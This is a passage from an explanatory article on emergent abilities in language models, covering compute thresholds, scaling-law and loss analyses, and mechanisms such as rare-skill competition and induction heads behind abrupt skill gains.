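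Each figure is an upper bound on the compute an ability needs with a particular dataset, architecture and prompt. A model of an untested size might have succeeded with less, and the gaps between tested sizes are often wide. Training compute rises almost ninefold between PaLM's 62 and 540 billion parameter models, and nearly fortyfold between Gopher's 7.1 and 280 billion parameter models. Each size is usually trained only once, so the figure bounds the least compute with which a run can succeed, and a typical run may need more.

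### How much the family matters

On a BIG-Bench arithmetic test, GPT-3's score rises above zero at about 2 × 10²² FLOP and LaMDA's at about 10²³. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beats chance, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) stay close to it. Training this PaLM model also took slightly less compute than training GPT-3. They suggest that PaLM may do better because its training data has more code and more languages, or because it splits numbers into digits. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, because each test would require training another model of that size.

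Sometimes the test favours one family of models. The questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, were selected because GPT-3 models got them wrong. No GPT-3 model scores above chance on it, but the largest Gopher model scores more than 20 percentage points above chance.

The model size a technique needs can fall quickly once people start working on it. In the first experiments with instruction tuning, it hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only those with 68 billion or more. Shortly afterwards, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and human raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to much larger ones.

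### Word in Context

A failure at the largest available size is easy to misread. Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one solved example in the prompt. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was the model's architecture, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it, or its training objective of predicting the next token. They proposed training a model of similar size that could use the text on both sides of a word.

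Chinchilla, trained with somewhat more compute than GPT-3, also failed. Google then scaled PaLM from about 3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the larger model scored well above chance, even though it still processed text from left to right and predicted the next token.

PaLM's success shows that the architecture did not rule the ability out. The architecture may still have mattered, because a model that reads in both directions might have needed far less compute. GPT-3's result supported only the claim that this recipe needed more than 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, if it could work at all.

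### Parameters, compute or loss on the horizontal axis

Chinchilla and Gopher both first pass MMLU at their largest sizes, 70 and 280 billion parameters. Their thresholds differ by a factor of four in parameters but are nearly the same in compute. Compute is the better axis for these two models, but it doesn't account for data quality or how well the developer divided the budget between parameters and data. The loss reflects both, so several researchers have tried it as the axis instead.

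Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained the two smaller models on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and gave each one twelve tests, six in each language. The tests covered trivia, everyday inference, reading comprehension, resolving pronouns, school and professional exams, and math word problems.

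Plotted against pre-training loss, the three models' scores fell on one curve for each test. At the same loss, a 1.5-billion-parameter model late in training scored about the same as a 32-billion-parameter model early in training. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems and their Chinese translation), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved.

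Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each model finished its full learning-rate schedule, which a checkpoint from the middle of a run has not. The points again fell on common curves, and none of the 28 models scored clearly above chance on the four harder tests. To check the pattern on models they had not trained, the researchers read losses and scores off the published plots for Meta's LLaMA models. Most points from the four LLaMA sizes followed the same trend. The first tenth of the largest model's run did not, possibly because the plots were smoothed.

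The jump on the two exams still appeared with continuous metrics. The Brier score (summed over the four options) improved before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75, which a model can reach by giving every option 25%.

These results led the researchers to redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. If η is the threshold and chance counts as zero, then

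score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss L falls. This definition can reproduce a threshold in model size. With the number of tokens fixed, loss follows a scaling law of the form L(N) = L₀ + (N₀ / N)^α, where N₀ and α are fitted constants. The condition L(N) < η then becomes

N > N₀ × (η − L₀)^(−1/α)

A smooth fall in loss therefore produces a sharp minimum size. But this minimum holds only for one number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which includes both penalties, gives an idea of the trade-off. For a target loss of 2.1, chosen only as an example, it gives:

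| Parameters | Tokens needed | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7.6 trillion | 6.8 × 10²² |
| 6 billion | 0.50 trillion | 1.8 × 10²² |
| 32 billion | 0.16 trillion | 3.0 × 10²² |

The smallest model needs almost four times the compute of the middle one to reach the same loss. Below about 650 million parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the size penalty alone keeps the loss above 2.1. The first row extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, so the exact values matter less than the pattern. If an ability depends on loss, its compute threshold varies with model size.

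As Du and colleagues acknowledge, a model's loss depends on the text and on how the tokenizer divides it. This is a serious drawback in practice, because their figure of 2.2 applies to their corpus and can't be compared with the training loss of another developer's model. They suggest measuring every model on one public text and correcting for vocabulary size.

### Equal loss without equal ability

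Models with equal loss on the same text can still differ in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) took models trained mostly on English and continued their training on another language, using either text only in that language or a mix containing 20% English. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on held-out text in the target language, and accuracy on multiple-choice exams in that language.

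With Llama 2 13B and Basque, the two versions reached almost the same perplexity, 2.79 without English and 2.82 with it, but the version without English scored 35.2% on the exams and the version with English scored 42.5%. The version with English scored higher in all six combinations of model and language, and in three of them its perplexity was slightly worse. Those three are the most convincing evidence, because lower perplexity can't explain the higher scores.

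The researchers traced the gap to in-context learning. They built a test called Copain that requires no knowledge of any language. The prompt shows short lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one item, and the model must work out the rule, such as picking the largest number. Llama 2 7B scored 44.7% before the extra training. When trained on Basque alone, its score fell almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered only to 20.1%. When the training included English, it ended at 43.4%. The model trained on Basque alone had learned the language but had lost much of its ability to use the examples in an exam prompt.

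The damage occurred long before it showed in exam scores. The two 7-billion-parameter versions did not visibly differ in accuracy until around step 3,000 of 10,000, when the version with English began to improve quickly. Including English in only the first tenth of training worked about as well as including it throughout. Regularly averaging the weights with their earlier values, to slow their change, also worked about as well.

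These experiments are consistent with the common curves that Du and colleagues found, since those models all trained from scratch on one mixture. A loss on Basque text measures how well a model predicts Basque, and two training mixtures can produce the same loss but very different levels of other skills. Loss therefore works well for comparing checkpoints and model sizes within one recipe, but poorly for comparing recipes.

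### Small models since 2022

Developers have since trained small models on far more text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, all trained on about 36 trillion tokens, and compares them with other base models, meaning models before post-training. Its 15 benchmarks include MMLU and GSM8K but not three-digit addition or Word in Context, so it provides data to update only part of the 2022 table.

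The smallest amount of compute in the table below comes from *It's All Training* (2026), a study led by the French company PleIAs. Its researchers trained two 600-million-parameter models, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs, as controls for a model trained on synthetic text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PleIAs controls | 0.6 billion | 0.16 trillion | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 24% and 26% | not reported |
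| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | about 18 trillion | 5.4 × 10²² | 48% | 42% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 53% | 60% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 63% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 67% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 73% | 88% |

The token count for Qwen2.5 assumes that its smallest model trained on the family's whole corpus, which is about half the size of Qwen3's. The Qwen team measured most of the scores itself, but *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (2025) independently reports about 52% on MMLU for Qwen3-0.6B with its weights rounded to 8 bits.

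The MMLU threshold has clearly fallen in terms of parameters, since GPT-3 failed with 13 billion and Qwen2.5 passes easily with half a billion. It is much less clear that the compute threshold has fallen, because Qwen2.5-0.5B used 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is inside the range that the GPT-3 family left untested. A GPT-3 model with 30 billion parameters would have used the same compute, and nobody knows whether it would have passed. Du and colleagues report that their 1.5-billion-parameter model had also begun to rise above chance. It used 2.7 × 10²² FLOP over its whole run, just inside the same range. Some of the apparent progress since 2022 may come from testing models at compute levels that the GPT-3 family skipped.

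The synthetic-text experiment is better evidence that data can lower the compute an ability needs. *It's All Training* compares models with the same architecture and compute, so only the training text differs. The model trained on synthetic questions, answers and reasoning, generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, averaged 42% on 22 multiple-choice tests. The controls scored 16 to 17 points lower, even after extra training on the answer format. However, the synthetic corpus contained multiple-choice questions and suited tests of encyclopedic knowledge. The model scored well below Qwen3-0.6B on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps.

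Results after post-training support the same conclusion. Zhao, Chang and Liu (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, report a model with 950 million parameters, trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, that equals or beats Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning benchmarks. By the 6ND estimate, its pre-training took 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used to pre-train Qwen3-0.6B. They credit careful selection of data from public datasets.

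The training data may also include practice questions for GSM8K. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the post-training data of SmolLM3, another small open model, included synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training set. The Qwen team used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, code, and questions with answers for pre-training. A low compute threshold on word problems today may therefore be partly the result of training on similar problems.

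### Few parameters, much compute

Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

is more than twice GPT-3's compute. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili, attributes the recent gains of small models to better data and to training well past the compute-optimal number of tokens.

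Small models of similar size can differ widely in training compute. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) lists an OLMo model with 1 billion parameters as trained on 4 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, and Llama 3.2 1B as trained on up to 9 trillion, which takes up to 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. Qwen3-0.6B is smaller than either but used more compute than both together. It used about 230 times as much as the PleIAs controls, which have the same number of parameters and stayed at chance on MMLU.

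To refute the claim that an ability needs large compute, someone would have to show the ability in a model trained with little compute, whatever its size. Qwen3-1.7B is small and passes MMLU, but it isn't a counterexample because it was trained with more compute than GPT-3. A small model may also fail for reasons other than its size. In the Qwen team's tests, Google's Gemma-3-1B scored 26% on MMLU and 2% on GSM8K, while the smaller Qwen3-0.6B did well on both.

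### Compute that the rule doesn't capture

Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to place a compute threshold. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It scores 81.4% on MMLU, while the dense Qwen3-14B, which uses all its parameters for every token, scores 81.1%. Calculated from active parameters, training took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen3-14B. A threshold measured on dense models may therefore be several times too high for a mixture-of-experts model.

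Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Qwen team used it to post-train their smaller models and found that it worked better than reinforcement learning and took a tenth of the computing time of the full procedure. The student's 6ND leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Even for a base model, 6ND leaves out the compute behind any synthetic pre-training data. The PleIAs model used only 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but larger models, including one with 12 billion parameters, generated its training text.

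Anyone claiming that an ability can arise with little compute has to include the teacher's compute, because the student may have acquired the ability only through text that a large model had to produce. A researcher who is just choosing a model to study can leave it out, since that compute has already been used.

Reinforcement learning adds to the training compute. The model generates many answers, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N more, so the total depends on the number and length of the answers, which developers seldom publish. The gains can be large. In the Qwen team's largest model, 170 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 70% to 85%. Models trained this way also write long chains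 of reasoning during the test, which uses compute that training totals don't include.

Base models avoid the last two difficulties, but not the problem of synthetic data. A researcher who wants to find the compute at which an ability appears should therefore test the base checkpoint first, then test the post-trained version on the same questions, and report the two scores separately.

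## Why rare skills need larger models

A small model may fail at a task because it has too few parameters to learn everything in its training text and uses them for what is common. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that larger models learn some tasks that a smaller one would miss however long it trained on the same text. The smaller model could often learn such a task if trained on it alone, but in a mixture it learns the more frequent tasks instead.

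### Loss that more data can't remove

The argument starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which unlimited training text removes the data penalty B / D^β but not the size penalty A / N^α. A small model with N_s parameters can therefore never match a larger one, with N parameters and D training tokens, if

A / N_s^α > A / N^α + B / D^β

For Chinchilla, the right-hand side comes to about 0.25 with the published constants. Any model with fewer than about 2.9 billion parameters has a larger size penalty than that. The answer depends heavily on the constants, though:

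| Constants | Chinchilla's size penalty | Chinchilla's data penalty | Smallest model that could match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.08 | 0.16 | 2.9 billion |
| The same fit without rounding | 0.09 | 0.14 | 3.9 billion |
| Refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.08 | 0.08 | 10.7 billion |

The refit is more trustworthy. *Chinchilla Scaling* attributes the difference to rounding and to a fitting procedure that stopped too early, and its constants fit the reconstructed data much better. They are still uncertain (B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293), so 11 billion is a rough figure.

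In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28, but Huang and colleagues cite the same law for exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.51 for data. These look like Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates of how fast the optimal numbers of parameters and tokens grow with compute. The mix-up affects one step of Huang and colleagues' argument, the claim that loss falls faster with model size when data is unlimited than under compute-optimal training. In Hoffmann's formula, loss falls as N^−α in both cases, because compute-optimal training keeps the data penalty at α/β times the size penalty.

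The conclusion survives the correction. Under the formula, a smaller model with unlimited data can match a compute-optimal larger one only if it has more than a certain fraction of the larger model's parameters:

(1 + α/β)^(−1/α)

With the refitted constants this is about a seventh.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the power law may not hold with unlimited data. The limit also applies to loss on one collection of text, not to test scores. Qwen3-4B scores 73% on MMLU, above Chinchilla's 67.5%, although it has far fewer than the 11 billion parameters that the refit would require to match Chinchilla's loss. The two models were trained on different text, so this doesn't contradict the formula, but it does show that the formula can't be used to predict which abilities a small model will lack.

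### Which features a small model keeps

Huang and colleagues studied what gets left out by building a problem simple enough to solve exactly. A network trains on a mixture of tasks, and task k makes up a fraction π_k of the examples. Each task depends on several features, which are directions in the input, and no two tasks share a feature. The strength λ_kj of feature j in task k is the error the network makes on that task if it ignores the feature. The network has width N, so it compresses each input into N numbers and computes the answer from them.

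They prove that the network with the lowest average error keeps the N features with the highest utility:

utility = frequency × strength = π_k × λ_kj

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the examples and another 5%, and the jth feature of each has strength 1/j². The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's first two have 0.05 and 0.0125. The rare task's first feature therefore ranks fifth overall, and a network needs a width of 5 to keep it.

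| Width | Common features kept | Rare features kept | Common-task error left | Rare-task error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 13% | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 13% | 39% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 7% | 24% |
| 16 | 13 | 3 | 5% | 17% |

A network with a width of 4 has learned most of the common task and nothing of the rare one. It is wide enough to learn the rare task, since the same network trained on that task alone would remove 87% of the error. If the rare task made up only 1% of the examples, the network would need a width of 10 to learn that task's first feature.

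Complexity matters as well as frequency. In this model, a task is complex if its strength is spread over many features, so that each has low utility. A common but complex task can therefore emerge after a rarer, simpler one, as the researchers found when they varied frequency and complexity.

Trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. With a mixture of 32 tasks, the measured errors closely matched the calculated ones, and only the wider networks learned a task that made up 0.25% of the examples. The researchers then trained networks of six of these widths for ten times as many steps, but the networks still did not learn the tasks that had not fitted.

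### The update-and-forget cycle

The theorem describes the best possible network but not how training reaches it, so it doesn't explain why a rare example changes a small network only temporarily.

Huang and colleagues show that the pull of the common tasks depends on how much of them remains unlearned. If δ is the remaining common-task error, weighted by frequency, and u₁ is the highest utility among the common features, then

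size of the common tasks' update ≤ 2 × √(u₁ × δ)

A wide network can learn the common tasks almost completely. δ is then small, so the updates from those tasks shrink and the network retains what it learns from a rare example. In a narrow network δ never gets small, so each batch of common examples keeps undoing what the network learns from rare ones.

The extreme case is a network with a width of 1, which can point its single direction at the common task, at the rare task or somewhere between. Suppose that a rare example turns it by a small angle θ₀ towards the rare task. After G steps on the common task with step size η, the remaining angle is

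θ_G ≈ θ₀ × e^(−2ηG)

With a step size of 0.01, about 14% of the turn remains after 100 steps and less than 0.01% after 500. If the next rare example arrives after that, the network has to start again.

The cycle ends at a critical width, the smallest width at which the rare feature is at least as useful as the common feature that would otherwise fill the last place. In the two-task example, the rare feature (0.05) is less useful than the fourth common feature (0.059) but more useful than the fifth (0.038), so the critical width is again 5.

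To test the role of forgetting, the researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task after each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept part of it and learned more with each batch. Longer gaps reduced what every network had learned by the end, and the reduction was far greater in narrow networks.

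### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues looked for the same competition in language models, using the training code of OLMo, an open model family. They trained models with nominal sizes of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training text. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into this text so that they could control exactly how often the tasks appeared.

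Both tasks use 100 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that indicates whether the first has the lower value. In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the last two digits of the sum of the first two values. The models were trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested on the other half. Training examples of a task appeared at frequencies from about 1,000 per batch down to one every ten batches, and the lowest frequency gives about 5,000 examples in a full run.

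Larger models learned the tasks from much less frequent examples than smaller models did, and they also solved pairs they had not trained on. On modular addition, only the larger models with more frequent examples did more than memorise the training pairs. Supplying 100 comparison examples every 100 batches also gave a higher loss than supplying one in every batch, although short gaps made almost no difference.

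These runs also qualify the finding by Du and colleagues that models with equal loss perform alike whatever their size. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, all model sizes followed roughly the same curve of task loss against general loss. With one example per batch, the smaller models levelled off one after another, and larger models did better on the task at the same general loss. Larger models also reached a lower task loss for the same training compute. General loss may therefore predict performance well on common skills but poorly on rare ones.

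The researchers then looked for the learned features inside the models. In a model that had learned the comparison task, they found a single direction in the first layer's activations that encodes the order of the 100 tokens. When they replaced a token's position along this direction with another token's, the answer changed as expected from the hidden values in 96% of cases, so the model was using that direction. For modular addition, they counted periodic patterns in the activations, which earlier work had found in networks that solve this task. Both kinds of feature formed faster in larger models and in models that saw the task more often. Models that had these features scored well on the test pairs.

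To measure interference, the researchers looked at the neurons that matter most to the comparison task. They compared the update these neurons receive from unrelated text with the update that would most improve the task, using cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The similarity averaged 0.10 (spread 0.09) in the 20-million-parameter model and less than 0.0001 (spread 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. Unrelated text clearly disturbs these neurons more in the small model. But a positive similarity means that the text happened to push them towards the task on average, so the measurement doesn't show erasure. Smaller models also kept less of the improvement from each group of examples, which is better evidence of forgetting.

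Huang and colleagues present their account as one part of the explanation, alongside differences in what models can represent and how efficiently they use data. They did not test larger models, models trained far beyond the usual number of tokens, or extreme frequencies. Of these gaps, training length matters most for anyone choosing a small model today, because the 1-billion-parameter model was trained on about 160 tokens per parameter, while Qwen3-1.7B was trained on about 21,000. The experiments also varied only frequency, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define.

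### Sharp thresholds for facts

The competition can produce a sudden jump when many items have the same frequency. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into educational web text. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of the mixture, then asked them for details such as a person's birth city or employer.

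For a given share of biographies in the text, the smaller models recalled almost nothing, but accuracy rose quickly to over 60% beyond a certain model size. Raising the share had a similar effect. A 70-million-parameter model's accuracy stayed near zero until biographies made up more than a quarter of the text. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of them when they made up 30% of the text, but answered 80% of the questions when they made up 40%. The transitions appeared in the loss as well as in accuracy.

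Longer training barely helped. With biographies making up 20% of the training data, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero.

They explain this as a knapsack problem, in which someone with a bag of limited size packs the items with the most value for their weight. A model lowers its loss most by giving each unit of capacity to whichever text offers the largest improvement. A fact that appears with frequency f offers a return proportional to f for each bit stored. Web text offers diminishing returns. If the loss on it falls as M^−α, where M is the model's capacity, the return on the next unit is proportional to M^−(α+1). A small model still gains more from web text. A larger model has already made the most valuable improvements there, so the facts become worth storing.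 Setting the two returns equal gives the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact:

f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Since all the biographies are equally frequent, they become worth storing at nearly the same model size.

To check the formula, Gu and colleagues made some biographies more frequent than others and found the lowest frequency at which each model still answered 80% of the questions. This threshold fell with model size M as M^−1.15, fairly close to the M^−1.28 they predicted from the loss on web text. With the measured exponent, a model with a tenth of the parameters must see a fact about 14 times as often.

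The evidence from existing models is less direct. In the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the minimum popularity required fell roughly as a power law with model size. But Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency in the training data, and how steeply the minimum fell differed between families. They also found sharp transitions on one simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line through two points. They expect such jumps to be less visible in real collections of text, where facts and skills differ in frequency and difficulty.

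### Many jumps, one smooth curve

The general loss falls smoothly rather than in steps, even if each skill has its own threshold. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. It proposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, or "quanta", each of which the model has either learned or not, and that models learn the quanta in order of how often the text requires them.

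Suppose that the kth most useful quantum helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), and that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A model with N parameters then learns the first n quanta, where n is proportional to N. Its avoidable loss is proportional to the total frequency of the quanta it lacks:

Σ k^−(α+1) over all k > n ≈ n^−α / α

The loss therefore falls as N^−α, a smooth power law made up of many small jumps. A task will improve suddenly if it depends on one quantum, or on several with similar frequencies, and gradually if it depends on many quanta with very different frequencies. This would explain why only some benchmark tasks appear emergent.

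Michaud and colleagues reproduced this with small networks trained on 500 subtasks of unequal frequency. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned each subtask only above a rough threshold in size, and they learned the subtasks approximately in order of frequency. The average loss followed a power law.

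Language models fit the account less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens in Pythia, a family of open models, across sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens the loss dropped at a single size, but for most it improved at several. Under the theory, those tokens could need several quanta, but a process with no discrete units would look much the same. The researchers say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They also note that some sharp drops may be noise because they had only one run per size, and the seed experiments of Zhao and colleagues show how misleading single runs can be.

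The theory also predicts how loss should fall with data. If the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data should be α / (α + 1). In the refit of Hoffmann's law in *Chinchilla Scaling*, α is 0.35, so the data exponent should be 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a later paper by some of the researchers who proposed the theory, also reports that the quanta model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. One possible reason is that the model treats skills as independent, when learning one may depend on having learned another.

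### Absent or blurred

A model with fewer dimensions than features may not have to leave any features out, because it can store them in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that this overlap explains much of how loss falls as models get larger.

They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of features, some more frequent than others, and adjusted a training setting to control how much the features' representations overlapped. With weak superposition, the networks kept the most frequent features and dropped the rest, as in the quanta model, so the loss depended on the total frequency of the dropped features. With strong superposition, the networks represented every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. In a space of m dimensions, the typical overlap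 between two directions is about 1/√m. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so the loss falls as 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. This held for many frequency distributions, though not for extremely uneven ones.

Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the output layer, and the average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The size-dependent part of the loss fell as m^−0.91, close to the prediction. They conclude that language models use strong superposition and that theories based on learning discrete skills describe weak superposition.

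These measurements concern tokens and may not extend to skills, because a model can have a direction for every token and still lack a circuit that compares two of them. Liu and colleagues attribute skills mainly to the transformer layers, which their small networks leave out. If skills did behave like tokens, a small model would have an imprecise version of a rare skill instead of none, and the skill would improve gradually with width. In the OLMo experiments, which address skills directly, the smaller models had not formed the features that the rare tasks require.

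Superposition weakens the exact predictions of Huang and colleagues' simplified network, which is linear and has independent features, so each feature needs its own dimension. A transformer can overlap features, so its critical width for a rare skill may be much lower than a count of features suggests. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, more overlap between concepts also makes it harder to trace what happens inside a model.

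### Trading frequency for size

If a small model misses a skill because the skill is rare, making the skill more common may work as well as making the model larger. In the two-task example, raising the rare task's share from 5% to 25% lowers the width needed for that task from 5 to 2. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency might be more efficient than enlarging the model.

Gu and colleagues tested this by removing some of the biographies from the training data. Their 410-million-parameter model had recalled almost none of the original 1.28 million. When they kept only half, each remaining biography took up a larger share of the training text, and accuracy rose to 37%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was nearly zero. The model learned more facts from a smaller collection, which is hard to explain if it lacked the capacity to store them.

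Developers can add only so much text about one skill, because it displaces text about others. When biographies made up 30% of the training text, the same model scored about 2 percentage points lower on general benchmarks. A developer can accept this loss for a few chosen skills but can't add text for everything a large model picks up from ordinary text. A compute threshold measured on one mixture of data may therefore depend as much on how rare the skill was in that mixture as on how much compute the skill needs.

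## Why skills appear abruptly during training

A model can have enough parameters for a skill and still lack it, because training hasn't yet produced the mechanism behind it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each batch, makes small changes that lower the loss at that moment. Some mechanisms have several parts that barely lower the loss until all of them work, so early in training gradient descent moves the parameters towards them almost not at all. The skill is therefore missing for a long time, then appears quickly. If this delay is longer in small models, and models of every size are trained on the same number of tokens, the skill will look emergent even though the small models had enough parameters for it.

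### Induction heads

The best-studied mechanism of this kind is the induction head, which works with a second attention head to continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text mentions "Dursleys", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "leys". When the name comes up again and the model has just read "urs", the two heads predict the next token in three steps:

1. In an early layer, one head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of the first "leys" now also holds a record that "urs" came before it.
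2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "urs", with these records and finds the match at the first "leys".
3. It copies "leys" to the current position, which makes "leys" more likely as the next token.

The same steps work for any tokens, including random ones, but they require both heads. The induction head matches records that only the early head provides, and nothing else in the model uses those records for this purpose.

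*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the training of a small transformer to 19 quantities. Three of them, which together form an induction head, account for the sudden drop in loss, and training only those three gives nearly the same loss curve. To see how such a sudden change can happen, suppose the benefit is the product of three strengths that all start at 0.01, and each strength grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. The benefit rises from one millionth at the start to 8 millionths after 50 units of time, one thousandth after 90, and 1 after 99.

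*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This is a broader measure than success at learning a task from examples. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. At a gap of 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near its start. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change left a visible bump in the overall training loss.

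Two changes that coincide may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. One-layer models never formed induction heads, because a single layer can't first write the records and then search them. The researchers altered the architecture so that each head could blend a token's search label with that of the token before it, which made the early head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing induction heads from small models that lacked the usual layers of neurons eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

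The evidence from large models is weaker because Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models and had only about 15 checkpoints of each. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they did find induction heads that also matched words across languages or recognised abstract patterns. They accept that some broader change, such as the model first learning to combine layers, might explain both the heads and the improvement.

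In-context learning appeared during about the same period of training in models of very different sizes. Induction heads therefore explain how a skill can appear suddenly during training, but not why larger models would have skills that smaller ones lack.

### When abilities appear in Pythia models

The link to size comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size has ten training runs with different seeds, and each run has 154 checkpoints. The researchers looked for four abilities:

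- copying the last token of a string that appeared earlier in the prompt
- completing a word that appeared earlier, such as adding "tion" to "atten"
- continuing a numbered list
- indirect object identification, which means working out that John must be giving something to Mary if the sentence mentions only the two of them

Each ability was tested with a single prompt and counted as present once the model's most likely next token was correct. All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned to copy, while some of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned to copy at very different points in training, but larger models learned earlier on average. The other three abilities also appeared earlier in larger models.

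Checking whether the most likely token is correct gives an all-or-nothing measure, but the probability of the correct token also jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is about 2 billion tokens and less than 1% of the run, so the data can't show whether the change was gradual within that interval.

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the last checkpoint without the ability with the first one that had it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt but made one head use the pattern recorded from the later checkpoint, without changing any parameters. After doing this for every head, they picked the 16 heads whose recorded patterns most increased the probability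 of the correct token and used all 16 patterns at once.

This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. One head was not enough. Copying, for example, needed one head that attends to the previous token and another that attends to the token to be copied, as in the induction mechanism. The rest of the earlier model could already use the right attention patterns, but its heads had not yet learned to produce them.

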